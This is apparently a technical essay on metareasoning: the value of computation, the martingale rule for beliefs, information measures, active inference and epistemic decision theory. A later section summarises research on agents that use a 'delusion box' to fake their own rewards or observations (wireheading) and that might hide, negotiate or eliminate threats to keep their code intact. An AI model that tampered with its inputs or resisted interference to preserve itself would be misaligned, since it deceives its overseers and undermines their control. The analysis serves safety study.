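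For N, only the first revision is ever necessary, because testing N doesn't change whether it is prime. A basic metalevel decision process is thus a partially observable decision process in which the hidden state never changes and every action except stopping only returns an observation. The ventilator problem fits this description less well, because the patient's condition can worsen while the system computes. Horvitz and colleagues account for this by penalizing the delay.

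A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process models a system that doesn't know the rules of its environment and learns them by acting. Each state in the model combines the physical situation with the system's beliefs about the rules. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, point out that such a system can plan without knowing how the environment behaves, as long as it knows how each outcome would change its beliefs. The usual example is a gambler at slot machines, who updates beliefs with the same arithmetic as in the previous section's worked example but learns only by making real pulls.

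Godara and Alemán combine this process with metareasoning in what they call a meta-BAMDP. Its state has three parts: the physical situation, beliefs about the environment, and "planning-beliefs", which record how far the agent has thought ahead. A gambler may know that a machine has paid out on three of four pulls but have traced the consequences of only a few possible sequences of future pulls. Pulling a lever can change what the gambler knows about the machines, while tracing another sequence changes only the planning-beliefs. The agent can also think, pull and think again, whereas in the earlier models it does all its thinking before a single decision.

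The combined problem grows very quickly. With two machines, brute force could solve it only for games of up to two pulls, and two theorems that rule out useless computations extended this to six. One of these theorems shows that the optimal policy never computes before a pull unless doing so will change which lever the agent pulls. With two machines, an agent that knew this could take the instruction to compute as proof that the other lever is better, and pull it without doing the calculation. Godara and Alemán exclude this by requiring the agent to base every pull on the values it has actually computed. They add that an agent that skipped the calculation would not have its results for later pulls.

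The loophole exists because their computations are deterministic and their method for finding the optimal policy uses the true values of the levers. Whoever derives the policy has already worked out what the computations would reveal, so the policy reintroduces logical omniscience. Hay and colleagues' policies avoid this problem because they depend only on the probabilities of results, and an instruction to run a simulation doesn't reveal its result.

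### The averaging rule

If a step only reveals something, the beliefs that follow it must average out to the belief before it. Let H be any hypothesis and let e range over the possible results of the step. Then

Σₑ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σₑ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up the separate ways in which H can be true. Probabilists call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. In the prime example, N passes the test with probability 0.2565, which raises the program's probability to 0.0339. Otherwise, the program's probability falls to 0. The weighted average is 0.0087, or 1/115, which is the probability the program started with.

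Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and put a cup over it, so the probability of heads is 0.5. Lifting the cup moves the probability to 1 or 0 with equal chances. A quick glimpse that is right 80% of the time moves it to 0.8 or 0.2, also with equal chances. The average is 0.5 in both cases. But reaching under the cup and setting the coin heads up moves the probability to 1 every time, which breaks the rule because the average is then 1 instead of 0.5.

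The rule therefore gives a formal way to distinguish finding out from bringing about, but it has to be used to compare actions before one is chosen. Once a person has firmly decided to set the coin heads up, they should already be certain that it will show heads afterwards, so their belief doesn't move either. Before choosing, they can work out what they would believe on average after a glimpse, after a full look, or after doing nothing, and the answer is 0.5 each time. If the average depends on which action they choose, at least one of the actions does more than reveal information. The converse doesn't hold, because turning the coin over without looking changes the world but leaves the probability of heads at 0.5.

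The rule also covers long sequences of steps, including ones where the system decides as it goes when to stop. Suppose the chess program from the first section initially gives the attack a 0.5 probability of being sound, and repeats its simulation, which is right 80% of the time, until that probability reaches 0.8. If the attack is sound, the probability will eventually reach 0.8. If the attack is unsound, the probability reaches 0.8 in a quarter of cases and otherwise sinks towards 0. Overall, it reaches 0.8 in 62.5% of cases, so the average is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5. This is no higher than the starting probability, even though the program can run the simulation without limit and stops only when the result favours the attack.

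Computing can still be useful. In the worked example, the first simulation leaves the estimate of the risky option unchanged on average, but it raises the expected value of the choice because the system can choose differently depending on the result.

### When beliefs drift for other reasons

The proof assumes that the system updates exactly by conditional probability and that results occur as often as it predicts. Real systems don't fully meet either condition, so their beliefs can drift in a predictable direction even when they have changed nothing in the outside world.

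Logical inductors obey the rule only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, the gap between each day's probability for a sentence and that day's expectation of its later probability shrinks to zero as the days go on. The probabilities act as prices, and if they rose predictably forever, a trader could profit by buying early and selling late. The gap can still be large for a particular sentence on a particular day.

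In Godara and Alemán's bandit model, the agent's value estimate drifts upward by construction. Before thinking ahead, the agent values its position as though it would pull the currently best lever until the end and learn nothing on the way. With two untried levers and two pulls left, that gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. The agent then works out what would happen if it pulled the first lever. After a win it would stay, with an expected 2/3 from the last pull, and after a loss it would switch, with an expected 1/2. The value becomes ½ × (1 + 2/3) + ½ × 1/2 = 13/12. This rise was certain in advance, and Godara and Alemán prove that in these tasks more computing never lowers the agent's estimate. The starting estimate is therefore a lower bound, and an agent that treated it as its best guess would consistently be too pessimistic.

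A wrong model of one's own computations has a similar effect. Suppose the chess program believes that its simulation comes out favourable for 80% of sound attacks and 20% of unsound ones, but the true figures are 90% and 40%. If half of all attacks are sound, 65% of simulations come out favourable. After one simulation, the program's average probability that an attack is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59. The rule still holds under the program's own model, and only someone who counts the results over many games will notice the drift. Errors like this are hard to avoid entirely. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a reasoner inside the world it models is smaller than that world, so the truth is not among the hypotheses it can consider.

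A stranger difficulty arises when a belief is about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim is false if your probability then is 80% or higher, and true otherwise. Over a long series of such claims, a logical inductor's probabilities settle so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. The averaging rule still holds in the long run, but a stronger principle fails. Normally, if you learned that tomorrow you would give a claim a probability of exactly 80%, you should give it 80% today. Here you should give the claim roughly 0, because a probability of exactly 80% tomorrow would make it false.

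A broken averaging rule is therefore a reason to suspect an intervention, but a faulty model can also break the rule. Telling the two apart requires checking the facts as well as the beliefs. When someone keeps setting coins heads up, their average belief rises to 1, and so does the share of coins that show heads. When the chess program's model of its simulations is wrong, its average belief rises to 0.59, but the share of sound attacks stays at one half.

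## Three meanings of the epistemic value of a computation

By the averaging rule, a computation does not change the system's belief on average. If the terminal reward were linear in the belief, the expected gains and losses from the possible results would cancel, and no computation would be worth running. The value of a computation therefore depends on how the reward curves. DeGroot points out in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the best expected utility available to a decision maker is always a convex function of their belief, so a spread of possible beliefs is worth at least as much as their average.

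However, many rewards are convex, and "the epistemic value of a computation" can refer to any of three kinds.

### Three rewards for one belief

Let p be the chess program's probability that the attack is sound. The exchange is worth 0.6 and the sacrifice is worth 0.1 + 0.8p.

A decision-quality reward is the expected utility of the better move. It stays at 0.6 until p reaches 0.625 and then rises. Russell and Wefald's programs used this kind of reward, as do the systems of Hay and colleagues.

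An accuracy reward suits a program that reports p and makes no move. A scoring rule compares the report with the truth. The Brier score does this with squared errors. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome, and log loss is its negative. With natural logarithms, a report of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the attack is sound and 1.61 if it isn't. Developers also minimise log loss when they first train a language model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this training as reducing the model's average surprise at the next word or word fragment, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

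Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual belief. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. For example, if the score is the probability the forecaster reported for the true answer, someone who is 70% sure expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming to be certain. Under the logarithmic score, a person with belief p who reports q expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

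A certainty reward depends only on the belief and is usually its negative entropy. The entropy of a belief p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the system is certain either way.

| Belief that the attack is sound | Decision quality | Accuracy if sound | Accuracy if unsound | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
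| 0.8 | 0.74 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |

When the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the decision-quality reward doesn't change, because the program still exchanges. The certainty reward rises. The accuracy reward rises if the new belief is closer to the truth about the chess position, and falls if it is further away.

### Log loss and mutual information

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Under the system's current beliefs, the mutual information between an unknown Z and the result Y of a computation is the expected reduction in the entropy of Z from learning Y. The chess program's first simulation moves its belief from 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, to 0.8 or 0.2, which each have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits.

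Tuisov proves that for a system that reports probabilities under log loss, mutual information and myopic VOC before costs are the same number. The proof starts with the expected loss of a report q by a system whose belief is p:

−Σ p(z) log q(z) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the belief. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)], the extra loss from reporting q when the belief is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. The best report is therefore the belief itself, and the expected loss from stopping now is the entropy H(Z). If the system runs the computation, sees result y and then stops, its expected loss is the entropy that remains, H(Z | Y = y). The myopic VOC is the expected difference:

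VOC = H(Z) − E[H(Z | Y)] = I(Z; Y)

The right-hand side is the definition of mutual information.

Both expected losses in this proof use the system's own probabilities. As long as the system scores itself this way, an accuracy reward and a certainty reward are indistinguishable. For example, at a belief of 0.2, the program's expected accuracy is 0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.8 × (−0.22) = −0.50, which equals its certainty reward.

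Information gain is an average, and a single result can leave the system less certain than before. If the chess program's first simulation is unfavourable, a favourable second one brings the belief from 0.2 back to 0.5 and raises the entropy from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. DeGroot argues that such an observation doesn't contain negative information, because it corrects a belief that was probably misleading. He measures the information in a result by using the new belief to compare the new best decision with the old one. At 0.5, the program's expected loss would be 1.32 bits if it kept reporting 0.2 and 1 bit if it reported 0.5, so the favourable result is worth 0.32 bits. An unfavourable result would be worth 0.12 bits. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.32 and 0.68, these values average 0.18 bits, which is also the expected fall in entropy.

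The same second simulation has a myopic value of zero for choosing a move, so a program that had to move immediately afterwards would have no reason to run it. A program that only had to forecast whether the attack was sound would still have a reason to run it.

### When the most informative computation is a poor choice

Tuisov shows that this disagreement can be arbitrarily large, even if the information is about the optimal decision itself. His counterexample has two independent unknowns, each with two possible values, and the decision is a guess at both.

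In a medical version, a doctor might have to judge which of two equally common strains has infected a patient and whether the patient is allergic to the usual drug. The chance of an allergy is 20%. Getting the strain wrong does little harm, so it has a weight of 0.1, while getting the allergy wrong has a weight of 1. Dividing the total loss by 1.1 makes the worst possible loss 1.

Without a test, the doctor picks a strain at random and assumes there is no allergy. The strain then contributes 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.045 to the expected loss, and the allergy contributes 0.2 × 1 / 1.1 = 0.18. A perfect test for either one removes its contribution. The strain test yields 1 bit of information and the allergy test yields 0.72 bits, so a doctor who maximised information gain would choose the strain test, even though it reduces the expected loss by only a quarter as much as the allergy test.

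In general, if the less serious mistake has weight ε and the more serious one has probability q, the ratio between the two values is ε/(2q). This ratio approaches zero as ε does, while the strain test still yields 1 bit. Someone who had to forecast both facts under log loss would be right to choose the strain test, so measuring in bits is correct for that task but not for the doctor's.

Tuisov also proves an inequality that runs in one direction. If the loss lies between 0 and L, and depends on the world only through the target Z, then

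myopic VOC ≤ L × √(I(Z; Y)/2)

with the information in nats. The proof first shows that when a belief changes, the expected loss of the best decision can change by at most L times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging over the possible results gives the bound.

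A computation that yields 0.02 nats can therefore be worth at most a tenth of the largest possible loss. The bound is useful for dismissing computations that would reveal almost nothing, but it helps little in choosing among informative ones. In the doctor's case, the bound is 0.59 for the strain test and 0.50 for the allergy test, while their true values are 0.045 and 0.18. The bound also applies only to the myopic value.

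The bound holds only if the target Z includes the sizes of the differences between the options, as well as which option is better. Suppose option A is better than option B with probability 0.6. In half of all cases, A is better by 10 or B is better by 1. In the other half, A is better by 1 or B is better by 10. A computation that reveals which half applies gives no information about which option is better, because the probability stays at 0.6. But it lets the system choose B when B has the higher expected value, which lowers the expected regret from 2.2 to 0.5.

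### Every valid measure belongs to some decision

Information gain might seem to be the purely epistemic measure, and decision value the practical one. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) based a measure on Shannon's information theory and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions.

DeGroot considers this distinction less sharp than it looks. Anyone who measures information has to choose a function that gives the worth of each belief, and he argues that this amounts to choosing a utility function in some decision problem. Negative entropy corresponds to reporting a distribution under log loss, negative variance to estimating a number under squared error, and the probability of the most likely answer to making a single guess that is either right or wrong. He cites his 1962 paper for the general result that, with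 finitely many possibilities, every suitably regular convex function of beliefs arises from some decision problem.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, turn this into an exact test. They call a measure of information valid if there is some decision problem in which it equals the value of the news, calculated as DeGroot calculates it. They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

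- News that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The expected total from two pieces of news is the same whichever comes first.

The last condition rules out some plausible measures of information, such as how far the probability moves. Take the coin under the cup. A glimpse that is right 80% of the time moves the probability by 0.3, and lifting the cup afterwards moves it by another 0.32 on average, for a total of 0.62. Lifting the cup first moves it by 0.5, and the glimpse then adds nothing. Because the totals differ, this distance can't be the value of information in any decision problem. Squaring each movement, which corresponds to the Brier score, gives an average total of 0.25 in either order.

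To prove that the three conditions are sufficient, Frankel and Kamenica construct a decision problem in which the only action is to report a probability distribution. The loss is the amount of information that learning the truth would give someone who believed the report. This loss is a proper scoring rule. The conditions for measures of uncertainty are even weaker. Any concave function that is zero at certainty equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem.

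Different decision problems can lead to the same measure. Besides forecasting under log loss, Frankel and Kamenica mention designing a code. An engineer who minimises the expected length of an encoded message, by assigning short strings of symbols to likely messages and long ones to unlikely messages, also faces a cost of uncertainty equal to entropy. They credit the forecasting version to a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly, which was about gambling. Suppose a gambler divides all their money between "sound" and "unsound" at even odds, putting a fraction q on the outcome that turns out to be true. Their money is multiplied by 2q, so its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 + log₂ q, which is the logarithmic score plus a constant. A gambler who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth therefore values every simulation as the forecaster does.

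Frankel and Kamenica also build these measures from simple decisions that depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, like the ventilator decision. If a forecaster advises clients whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the clients' average loss from uncertainty is proportional to p(1 − p), the expected loss under the Brier score. Weighting each threshold r by 1/(r(1 − r)) instead gives entropy. These weights are largest near 0 and 1, so log loss suits clients for whom the difference between 99% and 99.9% can matter a great deal.

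The mathematical form of a reward therefore does not determine whether the reward is epistemic or practical. If the forecaster and the gambler start with the same beliefs, can run the same simulations, and lose the same amount of reward per simulation, their metalevel decision processes differ only by a constant in the terminal reward. The same policy is then optimal for both, even though the forecaster wants an accurate report and the gambler wants money.

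The theorem proves that a decision problem exists, but that problem may be nothing more than making an accurate report, so the theorem does not show that all epistemic value is really practical. Whether a particular system's goal is money, accurate reports or anything else depends on facts that are not in the formula, such as what happens to the report after the system stops.

### Epistemic value in active inference

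The phrase "epistemic value" has its most formal use in active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, start from the premise that agents minimise a quantity called expected free energy. They split the quality of a policy into extrinsic value, which is expected utility defined by the agent's preferences, and epistemic value, which is information gain. Levine gives the expected free energy of a policy π as

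F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

where the sums run over time steps, x is the observation at each step and z is the hidden state of the world. The function g is a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. A creature whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, in Levine's example, and puts on a coat. The other term is mutual information. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* writes it as the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation, which is the same quantity.

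Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a standard test called the T-maze, in which an agent can go left, right or down to a cue, and may find cheese or receive a shock. If the two arms are equally likely to hold the cheese and the cue is fully reliable, visiting the cue has an epistemic value of 1 bit. An expected-utility maximiser would also visit the cue if the trip's disutility were small enough, but only to get the cheese. According to Levine, a utility maximiser values information only for its use in later choices, while an active-inference agent values it directly, one step ahead, as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

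Wilson and colleagues say these agents reduce uncertainty when they expect that to improve their future performance. That description fits the utility maximiser better than it fits the formula. The preferences g appear only in the first term, so the information term is the same whether the agent loves cheese or is indifferent to it. In the doctor's problem, the information term would favour the strain test, and only the preferences could outweigh that term.

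The terminology makes this difference harder to notice. *The graphical brain* lists "mutual information", "information gain", "Bayesian surprise" and "value of information" as other names for epistemic value, and cites Howard among the sources. But Howard's value of information is how much the information improves a decision, and Tuisov's counterexample shows that it can rank computations in the opposite order from information gain.

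Even the sign of the information term is open to interpretation. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that the term represents epistemic value or an exploration bonus under certain conditions, but add that in the theory of bounded rationality it can instead represent the cost of processing information. Frankel and Kamenica note that economists who study rational inattention also use the expected reduction in entropy as the cost of paying attention. Finding an entropy term in a system's objective therefore doesn't settle what the term represents.

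In active inference, an agent gets its observations mostly by acting in the world, for example by walking to the cue. If we drop the preference term and replace observations with computations, the theory's epistemic value becomes a certainty reward for a metalevel decision process.

### Certainty without accuracy

A certainty reward and an accuracy reward agree when the system calculates both from its own beliefs, but they can differ when someone checks its reports against the facts.

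Suppose a system gives a claim a probability of 0.99. Its expected log loss, calculated from that probability, is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or 0.056 nats. If claims like this one are true only half the time, the actual average loss is −0.5 ln 0.99 − 0.5 ln 0.01, or 2.31 nats. Reporting the true frequency, 0.5, would have given an average loss of 0.69 nats. The identity behind the log-loss theorem splits the 2.31 nats into 0.69 for the entropy of the claims and 1.61 for the divergence between the true frequency and the report.

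A system is calibrated if 90% of the claims to which it assigns probability 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated system's average log loss equals the average entropy of its beliefs, so accuracy and certainty rewards are equal on average. Without calibration, they can differ. Overconfidence makes the actual loss larger than the loss expected under the system's own beliefs, and underconfidence makes it smaller. For example, if a system assigns probability 0.6 to claims that are true 90% of the time, its expected loss is 0.67 nats per claim, but its actual average loss is 0.55.

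Miscalibration can also make a harmful computation look valuable. Suppose a bug makes the chess program reuse the same random numbers, so every run of its simulation returns the same answer, but the program still treats the results as independent. The first run moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and the expected and actual losses are both 0.50 nats. Two more runs move the belief to 0.985 or 0.015. The expected loss falls to 0.08, but the answer is still right only 80% of the time, so the actual loss rises to 0.85. That is more than the 0.69 the program would have lost by reporting 0.5 without computing anything.

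The program would receive a certainty reward for both repetitions. The extreme case of this failure is a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose its own inputs. A program that planned for accuracy would also repeat itself, because it would predict its score from the same faulty beliefs. But if its designers then score its reports against the truth, the program receives the loss of 0.85, and training on many positions can teach it to stop repeating itself. If the score were computed from its beliefs instead, the program would be rewarded each time it repeated itself.

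Roche and Shogenji argue in *Information and Inaccuracy* that mutual information is best understood as a reduction in expected inaccuracy. They reject the more common reading, a reduction in uncertainty, because it conflicts with the idea that more information leaves us in a better epistemic position. Their reading identifies accuracy as what makes certainty worth having. But the inaccuracy is only expected, and a system with a faulty model will estimate it wrongly.

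The same problem affects decision-quality rewards that rely on the system's own estimates, as those of Hay and colleagues do. After three identical favourable results, the faulty program values the sacrifice at 0.89, although its true value is 0.74. Callaway and colleagues' case for using such estimates assumed an unbiased model. Designers who can't be sure their model is unbiased need to score at least some decisions by their outcomes.

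## Goals about the world and goals about one's own beliefs

A forecaster who wants an accurate report and a gambler who wants money can still have the same optimal policy. Philosophers sort such goals by whether the mind or the world should change when the two don't match.

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything she thinks he is buying. Suppose "butter" is written on both pieces of paper but the basket contains margarine. The man has picked up the wrong item and corrects his mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective has written down the wrong item and corrects hers by changing the record. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

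A belief resembles the detective's record, and a desire resembles the shopping list. Several philosophers have tried to explain this difference without the metaphor, and Konek and Levinstein quote two of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019). According to Michael Smith, a belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when the person sees that it is open, while a desire that it be shut tends to persist and disposes the person to shut it. Lloyd Humberstone explains the difference by a background intention. The believer intends not to believe that the door is shut if it isn't, while the person with the desire intends that the door be shut.

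Konek and Levinstein read direction of fit as a claim about value. A belief is better the more accurately it represents the world, and an act is better the more it causes the world to be as the agent wants. In their example, God believes that there is light when there is none. The belief has no epistemic value then, even if it causes light a moment later. It becomes valuable once there is light, but only because it is now true.

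Smith's version is the easiest to apply to a machine because it concerns only how a state behaves. After each simulation, the chess program updates its probability that the attack is sound, but the utility of 1 it assigns to a win stays fixed whatever the simulations return, and guides its choice of move.

Whether a world-directed goal is met depends on how things are outside the system, and the goal gives the system reason to change them. The shopper's goal of having butter is an example. Whether a belief-directed goal is met depends on the system's own beliefs, or on how well those beliefs fit the facts. It is still a goal, so it has the direction of fit of a desire. The detective wants a correct record, and if the record is wrong, she has reason to change something. Normally she would correct the entry, but she could also make it true by putting a packet of butter in the man's basket.

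### Where the three rewards belong

A decision-quality reward gets its goal from the action the system takes when it stops computing. The ventilator system computes so that a patient gets the right treatment, and the computation has no other value.

Hay and colleagues reward the system's own estimate of how good its best option is. A chess program that could set its beliefs at will would therefore become certain that a sacrifice was sound and play it, whether or not it was likely to win. The reward represents a goal about the world only as long as the estimate tracks how the game will go.

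A certainty reward is entirely belief-directed. An accuracy reward depends on how well a belief matches a fact, so a system can increase it by changing either one. In the example of the coin under the cup, someone who starts out 50% confident of heads can leave the cup alone, look under it, set the coin heads up, or become convinced of heads without looking. In the table, uncertainty is the squared error the person expects given their own belief, and inaccuracy is their actual average squared error.

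| What the person does | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Chance that the coin shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cup alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Looks under the cup | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sets the coin heads up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Becomes convinced of heads without looking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who wants the coin to show heads has a reason to turn it to heads but no reason to look at it. If they want only to be certain which side is up, they have no reason to prefer looking to becoming convinced without evidence. Wanting to be accurate does give them a reason to avoid such self-deception, but not to avoid interfering with the coin, because looking at it and setting it serve accuracy equally well.

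### Agents that choose their own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents that can control what they observe. These agents resemble AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history so far. Each observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that the agent can rewrite. Initially the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can make it replace them with anything.

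Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future. They offer arguments rather than full proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If p is its probability that such a box exists and r is the average reward it expects without using it, then using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3 when r is 0.5.

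The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, halved for every step it takes. It judges success by its observations alone, so a fake success is as good as a real one. If the box can show a convincing success in three steps and the real goal would take ten, the agent uses the box as soon as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complex environment, it would make many errors before it learned to predict well. It would make fewer errors learning only that the environment contains a box, and it could then program the box to output a predictable sequence and never make another mistake.

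The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. The box can't help, because the program the agent wrote would produce the same output in every environment that contains a box. The agent can tell these environments apart only by observations from outside the box, so it has a reason not to alter its inputs. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

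The argument also works only if the box has no source of randomness, a condition Hibbard states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). If the box could toss coins, each toss would rule out about half of the remaining deterministic environments, and the agent's measure would count this as knowledge. The agent's resistance to delusion therefore depends on how it measures knowledge.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the agents that use the box are interested "only in some inner value", while the knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on what reaches its inputs, so despite its name, it has no reason to prefer success to the appearance of success. The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for a kind of accuracy, which it increases by making its observations fit its predictions instead of improving the predictions. The knowledge-seeker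 needs contact with the world but has no preference about the world's condition. It values an experiment that wrecks its surroundings as much as a harmless one that rules out the same environments.

Self-delusion also requires acting on the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit by including the function that distorts the agent's reward in the environment's state. The problem is more commonly called wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

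An agent that cares only about its inputs can still have reasons to interfere with much more of the world. Ring and Orseau consider what happens when the agent's code is part of the environment, where something could overwrite it. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box can then get the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so under certain conditions it should act just as an agent that aims only to survive would. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before it uses the box. The prediction-seeking agent wants predictable inputs, but these would blind it to danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it has to keep choosing intelligently in order to learn, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

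An agent with a goal about its own beliefs can therefore have many reasons to change the world as a means, because it can act on the world and outside events can affect whether it achieves its goal.

### Tying the goal to a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes a remedy for self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the state of things in the model. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would mislead him about how they are.

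In the simplest version, the utility of a history is the probability that the dogs are happy times the utility of their being happy, plus the probability that they are unhappy times the utility of their being unhappy. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that they are happy. If it programs a delusion box to show it contented dogs, it knows where the pictures came from, so its confidence stays at 90% and it gains no utility. Hibbard makes a similar point about films, which change his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

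The remedy needs a designer who can describe the dogs well enough for the agent to find them in a model it hasn't learned yet. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in every environment, and he supports the approach with two examples rather than a general proof. The remedy also works by giving the agent a goal about the world. An agent that cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to see them accurately, but also to feed them, move them or keep other people away from them. That suits a designer who wants a capable agent, but the designer of a non-agentic predictor wants the opposite.

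### Greaves's cases

Epistemologists also disagree about whether the pursuit of accuracy permits interference. Epistemic decision theory treats degrees of belief as options and accuracy as their utility. Its supporters want to explain rules such as Bayesian updating by showing that people who follow them end up with more accurate beliefs. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published several cases in which maximising accuracy seems to require plainly irrational beliefs.

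In the best-known case, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. These ten can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her.

Suppose Emily believes what she sees, so x = 1. Each of the ten children then comes out with probability 1/2. Her best estimate for each is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the child comes out, so her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Now suppose she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, so x = 0. That belief has the maximum squared error of 1. But all ten children are now sure to come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total is only 1.

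For any degree of belief x, with her other beliefs matching the resulting chances, the expected total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 3x²/2

This rises continuously from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1, so the more she believes what she sees, the less accurate she is overall. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe.

Another case, Leap, involves no obviously false belief. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. If his confidence is x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at both extremes. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would be indifferent between being certain that he would fall and being certain that he would land safely.

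### States and acts

Konek and Levinstein reply that these cases conflate the state of having certain degrees of belief with the act of adopting them, which we should judge differently. An act is good for what it causes, so Emily should judge it by what the world would be like if she performed it. A state of belief is good for fitting the world, so she should hold the world fixed and judge the state by how well it fits.

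In symbols, let c(w) be her probability that w is the actual world and let I(q, w) be the inaccuracy of the belief state q in that world. The expected inaccuracy of q as a state is

Σ c(w) × I(q, w)

and the expected inaccuracy that would result from adopting q is

Σ c(w if I adopted q) × I(q, w)

The two sums are equal if her beliefs don't influence the facts, but in the garden they do, and the sums differ greatly. After Emily takes the bribe, all eleven children are outside, and she has the evidence to know it. Being certain of all eleven would have an error of 0, while her own state has an error of 1, so by the standard for states she should prefer that certainty. But if she adopted it, each of the other ten children would have only a half chance of coming out, and her expected error would be 5. By the standard for acts, taking the bribe is still her best option.

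Konek and Levinstein use the standard for states to define people as epistemically irrational if they prefer, or given their evidence should prefer, another belief state to their own. Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe and rational if she believes what she sees. Bob is rational at any level of confidence, because his confidence always matches his chances. In another case, Alice's boss promotes her with probability 1 − x if her confidence in promotion is x. If her confidence is 0.3, she knows that her chance is 0.7 and should prefer a confidence of 0.7, but adopting it would lower her chance to 0.3. Her confidence is stable only at 0.5, where it matches her chance.

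This verdict on Emily needs an extra assumption. Once she has persuaded herself that there is no child in front of her, her expected error is zero by her own probabilities, so she sees nothing to regret. Konek and Levinstein add the principle that her estimates should follow the objective chances known from her evidence. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, because someone could offer a bribe for having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

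They have a good argument for choosing the standard for states. Any act can lead to more or less accurate beliefs, including building the Large Hadron Collider, reading a sister's diary or picking a breakfast cereal. Someone who leaves the diary closed passes up some accuracy but isn't epistemically irrational for doing so. Judging an act by the accuracy it produces is a practical evaluation, whether the agent cares about "accuracy or apple pie".

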